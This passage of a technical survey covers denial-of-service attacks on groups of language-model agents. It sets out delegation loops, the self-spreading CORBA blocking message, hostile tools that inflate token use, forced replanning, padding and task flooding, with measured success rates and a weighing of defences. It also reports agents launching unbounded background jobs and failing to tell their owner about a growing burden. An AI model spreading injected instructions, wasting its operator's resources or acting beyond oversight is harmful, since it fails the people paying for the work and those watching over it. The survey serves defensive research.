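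A rule against delegating back to earlier agents in the chain only works reliably if software enforces it. Malla and Siby published sample instructions for their file-handling agent, which tell it to pass on the chain of delegators and never delegate back to any of them. They didn't publish the instructions for the two agents in the Telephone Loop. If those agents had the same rule, web pages led them to break it in at least half of the trials with three of the four models.

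The check's main drawback is that it also blocks useful questions, such as the researcher's question to the coder about the language version. The researcher can get round this by ending its task with the reply "I need to know the language version", and the coder then sends a new request that includes the answer. This avoids the deadlock, but it takes an extra round of messages, and the researcher may have to redo some of its work.

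Checking the list also fails to catch loops that start from separate requests. Suppose the planner gives the coder and the researcher their tasks at the same time. The coder asks the researcher about libraries and attaches the list "planner, coder", while the researcher asks the coder about versions and attaches "planner, researcher". Neither recipient is on the list it receives, so both requests pass the check. The agents then deadlock if each waits for its answer before reading new messages.

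When requests pass between companies, a dishonest agent could leave names off the list. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that records the original requester and the delegation chain. They designed it to protect credentials, but it could also support a check for repeated callers if every request included it. Every participant would have to adopt it, and companies might not want to reveal which suppliers they use. The software should also keep the list out of the text the model reads where possible, since the Telephone Loop begins by getting an agent to disclose its role to a website.

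### Monitors that watch the messages

Another approach is to let agents delegate freely and detect deadlocks as they occur. Rowicki and colleagues place a monitoring program next to each service. The monitor tracks the service's incoming and outgoing messages without access to its code, and exchanges short messages called probes with the other monitors. In the classic version, which dates from the 1980s, each waiting participant passes the probe to the one it is waiting for. If the probe returns to where it started, the waits form a cycle.

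A monitor doesn't need a list of callers, so it can find the crossed requests that the list misses. Rowicki and colleagues prove that their monitors report every deadlock and no false ones, though a report may come some time after the deadlock forms. They checked the proof with Coq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, and built a working version for programs written in Erlang, a language common in telecommunications.

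The proof assumes that each service handles one request at a time, waits for one reply at a time, and eventually finishes if it gets the replies it needs. Language-model agents can break all three assumptions. CrewAI breaks the first when it starts a waiting agent on new work. An orchestrator may break the second by waiting for several workers at once, and an agent may break the third by searching forever without waiting for anyone. The monitors also can't detect a wait that doesn't involve a direct request, such as when the coder repeatedly checks the shared notebook for an entry that the researcher will never write.

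To break a deadlock that a monitor has reported, the system must choose a request to cancel and tell the agent that made it what happened. In a network that spans several companies, each company has to run a monitor and answer probes honestly. The proof doesn't cover a participant that forges probes.

Rowicki and colleagues accept that a central supervisor may be practical in a small system but could become a bottleneck in a large one. The online shop is small, and one company runs all five agents, so its orchestration software could keep the whole wait-for graph and refuse any delegation that would complete a cycle. This would prevent both the simple loop and the crossed requests, and seems better for the shop than caller lists or separate monitors.

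### Letting a new request cancel an old wait

A system can also allow calls back to a waiting agent by cancelling that agent's wait. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) uses this approach in SPELL, a programming language in which a model writes the program that controls its next steps. When a SPELL agent asks another agent a question and waits for the reply, it goes to sleep and the recipient wakes up. If the recipient was waiting for another agent, it drops that wait.

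In the shop, the coder is asleep, waiting for the researcher. When the researcher asks it about the language version, the coder wakes and the arrow from the coder to the researcher disappears. The planner and the researcher are now both waiting for the coder, which can answer.

To see why a cycle can never form, draw an arrow from each sleeping agent to every agent whose reply it is waiting for. There are no arrows at the start. The proof then takes four steps:

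1. An agent that is awake has no outgoing arrows, because waking up cancels its waits.
2. New arrows appear only when an agent asks a question and goes to sleep. Each of these arrows points to an agent that is now awake.
3. A new cycle would have to contain a new arrow and then continue from the agent it points to. That agent has no outgoing arrows, so the cycle can't continue.
4. When an agent finishes and goes to sleep, the arrows pointing to it disappear, and any agent left with nothing to wait for wakes up. Removing arrows can't create a cycle.

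If there are no cycles, following the arrows from any waiting agent eventually leads to one with no outgoing arrows. That agent must be awake, because a finished agent has no arrows pointing to it. So whenever one agent is waiting for another, some agent can act.

An agent that loses its wait has more to keep track of. After answering the researcher, the coder has to remember that it still needs a library and perhaps ask for it again. An attacker inside the group could also keep sending the coder questions, so it never has time to use the answers it receives. The proof guarantees that an agent is awake, but not that the work progresses. In a Telephone Loop, two SPELL agents could pass the same step back and forth indefinitely. This would be livelock, and it would use more resources than a deadlock.

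O'Connor limits the claim to waits between agents. Separate background computations can still wait for each other forever, and the proof doesn't cover file locks. It also assumes that the software makes each change to the graph cleanly when several messages arrive at once, but O'Connor says only that the implementation "appears to" do so. The proof applies to version 0.1.0 of SPELL, and version 0.4.0 has a revised communication protocol.

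The rule has seen little use. On ordinary benchmark tasks, O'Connor saw SPELL agents try to delegate to other agents only twice, and both attempts probably did more harm than good. In games that required agents to delegate and exchange messages while running in parallel, GPT-5.4 succeeded in nine of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. None of these trials included an attacker.

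## Messages that spread between agents and stop their work

A group of agents can also fail while none of them is waiting. In a denial of collaboration, an agent reads a message that makes it repeat the message and pass it on. The recipients do the same, and the group is soon so busy with copies that work on the real task stops. This is a form of livelock, and a deadlock monitor would not detect it because the wait-for graph has no cycle.

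Suppose the online shop's researcher finds such a message on a web page and repeats it to the planner and the coder, the two agents it can write to. The planner then repeats it to both reviewers. All five agents now have a copy, and the attacker only had to publish the page.

### Recursion and contagion

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) formally describe and test the attack in *CORBA*, short for "contagious recursive blocking attacks". They posted the first version in February 2025, and a later one appeared in ACL Findings in July 2026. The results below come from the first version, which counts an agent as blocked if, from some moment on, it always gives the same useless response.

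The first is recursion. An agent's input usually includes the conversation so far, including its own messages. If its useless response contains the instruction that caused it, the agent reads that instruction again on its next turn and produces the same response. Without recursion, it might respond to the message once and go back to work.

The second is contagion, in which the same response also reaches the agent's neighbours and acts on them as an instruction. Contagion alone can cause recursion wherever two agents can write to each other, because the neighbour sends a copy back. Stopping an agent from rereading its own output is therefore not enough to prevent recursion.

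Together, the two properties support the claim that the attack eventually blocks every agent that can be reached from the entry point through a chain of links. A blocked agent sends the message to its neighbours, which blocks them on their next turn, and they send it to theirs. An agent three links away is blocked after about three turns, and recursion keeps the agents blocked earlier from recovering.

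This assumes that every agent obeys the message every time, which real models don't. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of obeying each copy it reads, a message that crosses each link only once has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through to an agent four links away. But a blocked agent keeps resending the message, and after five copies its neighbour has a 97 per cent chance of having obeyed at least one. The 97 per cent figure assumes that the chance of obeying each copy is independent, but a model that recognises the first copy as an attack would probably refuse the others too.

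Two agents are also linked wherever one writes and the other reads. *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the data and tools that agents use, describes a "viral agent loop" in which one agent reads hostile content and writes it somewhere that a second agent later reads. The shop's notebook creates this kind of link, so the researcher is one link from the reviewers instead of two.

### What happened when every agent could hear every other

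Zhou and colleagues built their test groups with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks. In each of ten trials per setting, they put the attack message into one randomly chosen agent. They compared the attack with an earlier injection, which tells an agent to repeat its last action many times and to ask the others to do the same.

They report two measures. The proportional attack success rate is the share of agents that end up blocked. The peak blocking turn number is how many turns pass before that share settles at its highest value.

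In the first experiment, the agents shared their chat histories and every message went to the whole group. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of agents blocked by CORBA, then the percentage blocked by the earlier injection.

| Model and framework | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AutoGen | 100 / 100 | 84 / 80 | 79 / 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Camel | 100 / 100 | 98 / 90 | 92 / 64 |
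| GPT-4, AutoGen | 77 / 70 | 86 / 72 | 66 / 41 |
| GPT-4, Camel | 90 / 87 | 88 / 74 | 76 / 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, AutoGen | 63 / 73 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Camel | 70 / 73 | 76 / 72 | 54 / 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AutoGen | 70 / 87 | 22 / 74 | 30 / 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Camel | 67 / 77 | 60 / 68 | 36 / 39 |

CORBA's advantage with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 is small in groups of three and large in groups of ten. But with GPT-3.5, the earlier injection did better at every group size in both frameworks. The biggest gap is in AutoGen with five agents, where CORBA blocked 22 per cent of the agents and the earlier injection blocked 74 per cent. The entry agent makes up 20 per cent of a group of five, so CORBA may have hardly spread in that setting. Zhou and colleagues conclude that CORBA outperforms the earlier method and don't discuss the GPT-3.5 results that show the opposite.

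Most of the differences for Gemini are too small to interpret. In Camel with ten agents, the rates of 54 and 53 per cent differ by only one blocked agent across all ten trials. Agents in the same trial also influence each other, so ten trials of ten agents give much less information than a hundred independent tests would.

CORBA's peak came after an average of 1.6 turns with three agents, 1.8 with five and 1.9 with ten. These averages were the same for all four models in both frameworks, so they probably reflect the order in which the software let agents speak rather than how readily each model obeyed. The timing also doesn't indicate how high the peak was, since with five agents GPT-3.5 peaked at 22 per cent and GPT-4o-mini at 98 per cent, both after 1.8 turns.

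### How topology changes the spread

The second experiment restricted which agents could write to which others. The cells again show CORBA's percentage first, and the last column shows the range of CORBA's average number of turns to peak across the four models.

| Topology | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Turns to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 96.67 / 73.33 | 91.67 / 71.67 | 93.33 / 71.67 | 98.33 / 81.67 | 3.7–4.4 |
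| Ring | 98.33 / 51.67 | 85.00 / 53.33 | 91.67 / 46.67 | 88.33 / 56.67 | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 88.33 / 43.33 | 78.33 / 45.00 | 78.33 / 43.33 | 86.67 / 45.00 | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 85.00 / 48.33 | 56.67 / 36.67 | 85.00 / 43.33 | 91.67 / 51.67 | 4.9–7.6 |
| Random | 73.33 / 35.00 | 75.00 / 56.67 | 71.67 / 31.67 | 66.67 / 45.00 | 5.8–6.3 |

CORBA did better here in all 20 comparisons, including those with GPT-3.5, probably because a message now has to travel through other agents. The earlier injection peaked on the first turn in every topology, which suggests that it reached the entry agent's neighbours and usually no further.

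A rough calculation supports this. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixtieth, which is consistent with six agents over ten trials. If a message blocks a randomly chosen agent and its immediate neighbours and then stops, it blocks on average 44 per cent of a six-agent chain (measured at 43 to 45 per cent) and 50 per cent of a six-agent ring (measured at 47 to 57 per cent). The calculation doesn't fit the star, where it gives 44 per cent but the earlier injection blocked at least 72 per cent.

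The spread of these messages depends more on the distance between agents than on the number of links. A star and a chain of six agents both have five links, but agents in the star are at most two links apart, while the ends of the chain are five apart. For all four models, CORBA spread fastest in the star, then the ring, then the chain, and it blocked a larger share of agents in the star than in the chain.

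Few of these groups were blocked completely, so the reachability claim is an upper limit, not a prediction. The random graphs had some of the lowest rates, perhaps because some agents had no path from the entry point.

In a third experiment, six agents talked freely, and CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns. This experiment added open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But the agents in all three experiments were conversing without an assigned task, so the results don't show how agents working to finish a program by a deadline would react. Neither measure shows how many tokens the attack uses. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. In the Telephone Loop trials, which tested a different attack, hostile pages never drew Claude Sonnet 4.6 into a loop, so newer models may well resist repeat-and-forward messages too.

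### Whether the agents were compromised

Each blocked agent follows a planted instruction. The entry agent receives it from the attacker, and the others from another agent. As with other injections, it is debatable whether this attack compromises any agent.

Unlike ordinary prompt injection, this attack spreads without further effort from the attacker, who needs to reach only one agent. The group's own messages carry the injection to the others, so the attacker doesn't have to find a separate way to reach each one. The reviewers might never open a web page, but they still receive the message from the planner, whose instructions they are meant to follow.

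### Runaway exchanges between deployed agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to start endless loops among agents that ran continuously in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and a shared chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The loop experiments used Ash and Flux, two agents running the model Kimi K2.5. The instructions came from a "non-owner", someone who could talk to the agents but had no authority over them.

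Four attempts had quite different results:

- The non-owner asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
- The non-owner asked Ash to update a file and also watch it for changes, so that each check would cause another. Ash handed the job to two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- Ash started a conversation with Flux about their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux, but sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes.
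- The non-owner told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The fourth attempt shows that two deployed agents can sustain a loop for a long time after a non-owner starts it. The non-owner instructed both agents directly, so this isn't contagion. The exchange used under 7,000 tokens a day, and its total was about that of a short coding session, going by the range in *HiveMind*. An attacker who wanted to run up a bill would do better to make agents call expensive tools.

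Besides repeating themselves, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. At a glance, the log would have looked like two colleagues working together.

Shapira and colleagues ran these tests because of an earlier false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. A long exchange in a log is therefore weak evidence of a loop until someone has checked what triggered each message.

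Runaway exchanges can also start without an attacker. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one Claude agent, Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's offices and another, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". One message gives the duration as 12 hours 47 minutes, but this figure deserves little trust because the same message lists an infinite sales pipeline on four continents. Anthropic eventually dealt with the rambling through more aggressive prompting, but gives no figures on how well this worked.

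### Detecting repeated messages

A filter that looks for dangerous content is poorly suited to this attack, because the message contains nothing violent or illegal. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate messages for danger as the agents exchanged them, and this stopped the attack less than a quarter of the time. They also measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model and is often high for strange-looking attack text. With Llama 3 8B, perplexity was nearly the same for CORBA (1.95) as without an attack (1.93).

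These tests aren't quite a fair measure of monitors in general, because GPT-4o's instructions were to watch for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, and didn't mention repetition. Software could instead compare each outgoing message with the last few and hold it back if it is nearly the same as one of them. Exact copies are easy to catch, but models reword what they pass on, so the comparison has to allow for differences in wording.

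The more the check allows for, the more useful messages it holds back, because agents have good reasons to repeat themselves. A reviewer may reject three versions of the code for the same fault, and an agent that gets no answer should ask again. Repetition across several agents is a better sign of a spreading message than repetition by one, since a reviewer's complaint rarely appears in the researcher's messages. This check would still have missed the exchange between Ash and Flux, because the subject kept developing.

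### Limiting how far a message can travel

Internet routers discard a packet after a fixed number of hops, so a routing mistake can't keep it circulating forever. Agents could use the same rule: each message would carry a counter that falls by one every time an agent passes it on.

It's hard to define what counts as passing a message on when agents do it. A router forwards the same packet, while an agent writes a new message that may not derive from the one it just read. The safest approach is for the software to make every message inherit the counter of the message that prompted it. This catches reworded copies, but it also limits legitimate work. With a limit of two, the planner can ask the coder and the coder can ask the researcher, but the researcher can't ask anyone else. The same limit gives no protection in a star network, where two hops are enough to reach every agent.

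Software can also limit what returns to an agent as input. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies hostile text that survives in agents' files and spreads from there. It proposes rules to stop text from re-entering an agent's context through the file the agent wrote it to, and to stop free-form summaries from becoming trusted long-term memory. A third rule restricts high-risk actions once an agent has read exposed content. For the shop, this could mean a notebook with fixed fields for a library's name, version and licence. These fields would leave little room for an instruction to repeat something, but they would also prevent the researcher from recording an unexpected warning.

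An agent needs software that lets it stop responding. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* tests, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then responded again whenever someone addressed it. It had no way to mute a conversation. A mute function would let an agent leave a loop it has detected, but the agent might then miss a real request.

### Cutting links and isolating agents

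Wider separation between agents in the network slows the spread. In the CORBA experiments, a chain took about two turns longer than a star to reach its peak, and fewer of its agents ended up blocked. But a planner at one end of a chain can reach the last agent only through all the others, and each handover takes time and may lose detail. The random graphs did better in some respects, but few companies would connect their agents at random.

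Removing message links also achieves little if the agents still share a notebook. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of multi-agent systems, makes the general point that blocking one step doesn't protect a system while another route remains open. It also warns about effects that outlast the original compromise. The background programs that Ash started would have kept running after its owner deleted the conversation.

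Another option is to keep the links and cut off an agent once it misbehaves, which *SAIGuard* (2026) describes as the usual approach. A detector examines each agent's output, and the system removes the agents judged harmful, along with their links. The detector can act only after an agent has produced bad output, and by then the agent may have sent it. When every message goes to the whole group, CORBA peaks within two turns, which leaves almost no time to act. Slower topologies leave a few more turns. Isolation also works badly at the centre of a star, since removing the shop's planner would stop the shop, as the attacker intended.

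Checking messages before delivery avoids the delay. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tests a defence of this kind, T-Guard, against instructions that spread through a network of agents. It blocked 94.8 per cent of attacks on average, and 97.4 per cent in a mesh. Rates were lower in chains and rings, probably because denser connections give more chances to detect and contain an attack. Removing links to limit the spread of messages may therefore also weaken the defence. It isn't clear that T-Guard would do as well against CORBA, whose messages look harmless.

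T-Guard also flagged about 3.5 per cent of harmless inputs. The chance of a false alarm grows when work passes through several agents. If each of five handovers had an independent 3.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about one job in six would have at least one.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) argues that checks on individual agents miss how bad information travels to a group's final decision. Its method estimates each agent's influence across the whole graph and adds less than 10 per cent to the running time. The method suits attacks that corrupt an answer, but if an attack stops the agents from working, they may never produce an answer to trace back from.

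## Driving up cost and delay by giving agents too much to do

An attack can also leave every agent working on its real task but make that task take far more effort than it should. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes limits on what agents spend, counts such an attack as successful even if the agents deliver the right result, because someone has to pay for the wasted work.

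The amplification factor is a run's resource use under attack divided by the same run's resource use without the attack. An attack that raises the price of a job from £1 to £10 has a factor of ten. Researchers measure resource use in tokens, money, energy or time, and one attack can have a large factor on one of these measures and a factor close to one on another.

### Three ways to add work

The number of tokens a request uses is roughly the number of subtasks the agents create, times the rounds each subtask takes, times the tokens a model reads and writes in each round. An attacker can raise any of the three. In the online shop, a claim on a web page that every currency needs its own compliance check could lead the planner to create dozens of subtasks. An exchange-rate feed that keeps returning errors adds rounds, and an enormous documentation page adds tokens to each round. Doubling all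 three numbers makes the job about eight times as expensive.

The number of subtasks can grow quickly when agents delegate. Suppose an agent delegates a request to four others, each of those delegates to four more, and each of those delegates to another four. One request then causes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 model calls. At 5,000 tokens each, that is 425,000 tokens. If something makes the group discard its work and replan from the beginning twice, the total triples to 1,275,000 tokens.

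| Version of the job | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four helpers per agent, three levels | 85 | 425,000 |
| Five helpers per agent | 156 | 780,000 |
| Four helpers per agent, four levels | 341 | 1,705,000 |
| Four helpers, three levels, two needless replans | 255 | 1,275,000 |
| Five helpers, three levels, two needless replans, 10,000 tokens per call | 468 | 4,680,000 |

The last version costs 11 times as much as the original, although no single change more than triples the cost. Adding a level raises the cost much more than giving each agent an extra helper. Few real groups look like this tree, because it requires every agent above the bottom level to delegate. The shop's reviewers, for example, delegate to nobody. This growth is most plausible in systems where agents can start new workers, as they can in some coding tools.

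Multiplying the three numbers can also underestimate the cost, because a model usually reprocesses the conversation so far each time it acts, and every extra round makes that conversation longer. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total over a ten-round subtask, and nearly four times as many, 210,000, over a 20-round subtask.

An attacker can add cost and delay by getting useless text into the conversation early, because agents reread it every round. Chen and colleagues call this persistent context amplification. If an agent opens a 20,000-token page in the first of 20 rounds and never drops it, the agent reads an extra 400,000 tokens. Some model providers charge less for input they have already processed, which reduces the added cost.

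### A hostile tool that still gives the right answer

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured an attack by a tool operator. The agent has a genuine reason to call the tool, but the tool's server draws it into a series of long, unnecessary calls before returning the correct result. The attacker doesn't touch the model, its instructions or the user's request. The server misinforms the agent about what the tool needs, though this could also be called injection, because the server's text contains instructions for the agent's next step.

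The tests covered six models and two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench (261 queries) and BFCL (203 queries). Average output under attack exceeded 60,000 tokens per query in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. The table shows three of them.

| Model and benchmark | Normal output (tokens) | Output under attack (tokens) | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
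| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

The highest factor, 658, comes from the combination with the shortest output under attack. Mistral Large normally needed only 87 tokens, so almost any long exchange would have produced a huge ratio. Seed-32B wrote about 28,000 more tokens under attack than Mistral Large did, yet had the lowest factor of the 12. The absolute number of tokens is therefore more useful for predicting an operator's bill. At $10 per million output tokens, the Mistral query would cost about 57 cents instead of a tenth of a cent. A service handling 10,000 such queries a day would pay about $5,700 instead of $9.

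The attack counted as a success only if the agent made the long calls and answered the user correctly. This happened in 76 to 96 per cent of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the attack, the agents answered 84 to 100 per cent correctly. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues describe the two sets of rates as close, which is fair for Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench (96 against 98 per cent). The largest gap was 19 percentage points, for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek on BFCL, so some users would have had another sign that something was wrong.

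Two safety models given the whole exchange flagged the attack in under 3 per cent of cases, as did the agent itself when prompted to check its own behaviour. As with CORBA, there was no harmful content to find, and the agent's extra calls looked like a tedious but necessary part of the task.

A cap on each reply doesn't control the total, because the limit on the whole job grows with the number of replies. The software in the experiment limited every reply to 16,384 tokens, so six replies could use up to 98,304. The highest average in the experiment was 90,298. An older attack called OverThink, which hides a decoy puzzle in the agent's input so that the model reasons about it at length, works within a single reply, and its averages never passed 13,053 tokens. A limit on the whole job would cap the total, although an attacker could still use up whatever the limit allowed.

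All of these tests used one agent in a simulator, with fixed tool results and tasks that needed only one tool, so it is an inference that the extra token use would multiply across a group. If the 64 agents at the bottom of the delegation tree each called the hostile tool once and wrote 60,000 tokens, they would use 3.84 million tokens, nine times what the whole job normally uses. The total might be lower if the group called the tool once and shared the answer, or higher if agents passed the long exchanges up the tree for others to read.

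### Making agents start again

In forced replanning, the attacker gives a group of agents a reason to abandon a working plan. For example, the exchange-rate feed might falsely report that it no longer supports the chosen library, just after the coder has finished using it. Chen and colleagues describe a general version, in which repeated errors, timeouts or invalid feedback lead an agent to retry, change its settings and replan without making progress.

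The damage depends on when the false report arrives and how much work the group discards. In the tree of 85 calls, a report that arrives before the first delegation wastes one call, while a report that arrives at the end can waste all 85. A planner that redoes only one of its four branches repeats 21 calls (105,000 tokens) instead of 85 (425,000 tokens). The attacker therefore does the most damage with a late report about something every branch depends on.

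Agents sometimes have to replan because tools fail and plans turn out to be wrong, so a group can't protect itself by never replanning. Chen and colleagues point out that unlimited retries give an attacker more chances to waste resources, but stopping at the first failure throws away good work. If each new attempt comes with a new budget, an attacker can also renew the budget by causing a failure.

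An attacker can also make an agent believe that a finished task isn't finished. *LoopTrap* (2026) tests such attacks on eight agents. Even simple versions that weren't tailored to each agent succeeded 57 to 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to suggestions that the task had further stages, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro were more vulnerable to claims of authority. A defence that protects one agent in a mixed group may therefore leave another exposed.

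In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to make whole groups of agents repeat work. In tests on single agents, an injected instruction to keep repeating actions raised the share of failed tasks from 15 to 59 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9 to 32 per cent with GPT-4, and from 11 to 88 per cent with Claude 2. The attacker in these tests could write directly into the user's request, which is a strong assumption. The paper first appeared in July 2024, and the models it tested are now mainly of historical interest.

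In the group tests, the attacker controlled one agent and used it to pass the instruction to others. The attack caused failures in 30 per cent of cases when several email agents wrote to each other, and in 80 per cent when an agent that analysed spreadsheets sent its results to an email agent. The spreadsheet agent had ignored the same kind of instruction every time it appeared in a file, so a more resistant agent can still carry an attack to a weaker one. But the attacker also had more direct control in the spreadsheet test, so the higher failure rate may be due to that control, to the mix of agents, or to both.

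These percentages measure failed tasks and don't give an amplification factor. An agent that repeated itself until it reached its step limit clearly wasted effort, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens it used. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of token exhaustion through tools, notes that evaluations rarely separate resource use from whether the agent finishes, whether its answer is right and whether the user would notice a problem. The tool-server attack shows that all four can change independently.

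### One hostile member in a group of four

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of added cost in a group. The experiments used AgentNet, a system without an orchestrator, in which each agent does the part of a task it can handle and passes the rest to an agent of its choice. Each of the four agents held some of the information needed to answer a question, so they had to cooperate. In each trial, the attacker controlled one randomly selected agent.

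The attacker tried four ways of adding work:

- Poor delegation: it always passed the task to the least capable agent available.
- Livelock: it gave another agent work, told that agent to send the result back, and repeated this.
- Padding: it added a large amount of text to the task for every later agent to read.
- False coordinator: it rewrote the task to say that all work had to go through it.

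The next table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol. Laws and colleagues ran 20 tasks five times each, and the factors come from the 63 to 69 per cent of runs in which the task reached the attacker.

| Attack | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time | Handovers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,440 | 1,690 | 45 seconds | 2.9 | 91% |
| Poor delegation | 3.7× | 2.4× | 2.7× | 6.7× | 74% |
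| Livelock | 3.5× | 2.5× | 2.4× | 12.3× | 82% |
| Padding | 7.7× | 0.9× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 84% |
| False coordinator | 5.8× | 2.5× | 2.7× | 12.3× | 79% |

Padding used more input tokens than any other attack, but output fell slightly and the run took only about 30 per cent longer. A user waiting for the answer might not notice, and a monitor that counted only output tokens would miss the attack. Livelock raised the number of handovers from about three to 36, but input tokens rose only 3.5-fold because the average handover used much less text. Counting handovers would detect livelock easily but greatly overstate the increase in cost.

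These factors are far below 658, but they don't show that groups are safer than single agents, because the attacks, models and tasks differ. The starting points differ too. The normal job here used 24,440 input tokens, while the normal job in the most extreme case from *Beyond Max Tokens* used 87 output tokens. A 7.7-fold increase on this job adds about 160,000 tokens.

The comparison could exaggerate the attacks' effect, since a longer run has more chances to reach the attacker. But the bias seems to be small. Laws and colleagues also tested attacks that tried to extract private information, and in those tests the runs that reached the attacker used 0.8 to 1.1 times the normal input.

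The smaller Qwen3.8-27B often stopped early, so tasks reached the attacker in only about half of its runs. Its input tokens rose at most 4.1-fold. Padding raised them only 1.5-fold because the model could read just 32,768 tokens at once, so the attacker had to add less. Qwen's accuracy rose from 38 to 43 per cent with poor delegation. Laws and colleagues think the extra handovers gave the agents more chances to share what they knew, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

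Laws and colleagues trace the extra work to its source by having each agent sign its messages and include a fingerprint of the previous message, which produces a record that no agent can secretly alter. The other agents detected padding and the false coordinator during the run, because both change the user's task, but they could narrow the blame only to a pair of agents. For the other two attacks, a language model read the record afterwards and identified the attacker in all the livelock runs and 92 per cent of the poor-delegation runs. The researchers had told the model that an attack had occurred, so these rates don't show how often it would flag an honest agent after a job that was slow for ordinary reasons.

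### Flooding a group with tasks

Task flooding means sending a system more work than it can handle. Each request can be valid on its own. Flooding is easier when agents delegate widely, because the attacker sends one request and the group turns it into many. If each request triggers the tree of 85 calls, 100 requests produce 8,500 calls, but a limit on incoming requests counts only 100.

Shapira and colleagues tested a simple flooding attack in their live laboratory. A non-owner separately asked two agents to remember all their conversations, then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. The email server stopped working after ten emails. Neither agent told its owner about the growing storage burden. Most commercial email services could handle about 100 megabytes of attachments, so the agents' silence matters more here than the server's failure. The agents also kept a file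 on the non-owner that grew with every exchange. If an agent reread such a file each time, the flood would also raise its token costs.

Other floods target the systems that agents use to find and contact each other. Many groups rely on a registry, a directory where agents list their skills. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) finds that the Agent Communication Protocol is the most exposed of those it compares, because rate limits are optional and anyone can submit an entry without proving their identity. An attacker could register thousands of invalid agents or query the registry until honest agents got no answer. In another protocol, CORAL, an attacker might flood the server with requests to open new sessions. Agents that authenticate each other directly have no shared directory to flood.

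A remote agent could also keep its client busy after accepting a job. Lotfi and colleagues note that Agent2Agent lets the remote agent pause a task any number of times to request more information. If the shop hired an outside reviewer through this protocol, the reviewer could respond to every answer with another question, and the shop would have to do another round of work each time.

In networks where agents pass updates to several others, a flood of messages can multiply as it spreads. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) warns that an attacker could start many false updates and let the agents distribute them. Unlike with CORBA's self-spreading messages, the attacker doesn't need to persuade agents to repeat these updates, because agents in such networks normally repeat updates anyway. A hop limit would help here too, as would a cap on how many updates an agent forwards in a given time,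 but both slow down genuine updates.

Several catalogues include related threats. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) lists "recursive DoS" (denial of service), in which repeated delegation causes deadlocks or endless loops. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) lists resource exhaustion for four agent protocols, along with "contagious recursive blocking", which it describes as agents creating tasks recursively until they deadlock. The CORBA experiments share that name, but they aren't evidence for this entry because they measured agents repeating a message rather than creating subtasks.

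Four of these threats appear untested on running groups of language-model agents: flooding a registry with invalid agents, opening sessions in bulk, making endless requests for more information, and creating subtasks that keep creating subtasks. The mechanisms are plausible, and older network services have suffered similar floods. But nobody seems to have measured how much work an attacker must put in, or how far a real group would go before its software stopped it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, reviewed research published mainly between 2022 and 2025 and found that defences for individual models were well established, while work on interactions between agents was still largely exploratory.

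### Waiting for one slow agent

A planner that needs answers from four agents can finish only when the slowest one does. If three agents take a minute and the fourth takes 20, the job takes 20 minutes. A tool operator can cause this delay by answering late. Delegating to more agents makes such delays more likely. If each agent has an independent 5 per cent chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 19 per cent with four agents and 96 per cent with 64.

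Giving agents too much to do may be the simplest attack on a group, but few studies have measured it directly. Laws and colleagues let their attacker delay a task for any length of time, yet none of their four attacks relies on delay.

A shared agent can also become slow because too many others need it. Suppose every team at the shop's parent company sends its code to the same reviewer. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from sending a request to receiving the answer:

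average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

If the reviewer can serve ten requests per minute and six arrive per minute, the average time is 1/4 of a minute, or 15 seconds. If arrivals rise to 9.5 per minute, the average time is 1/0.5, or two minutes. A 58 per cent increase in requests makes the delay eight times as long. An attacker who sends three or four harmless requests per minute can cause a serious delay without exceeding the reviewer's capacity.

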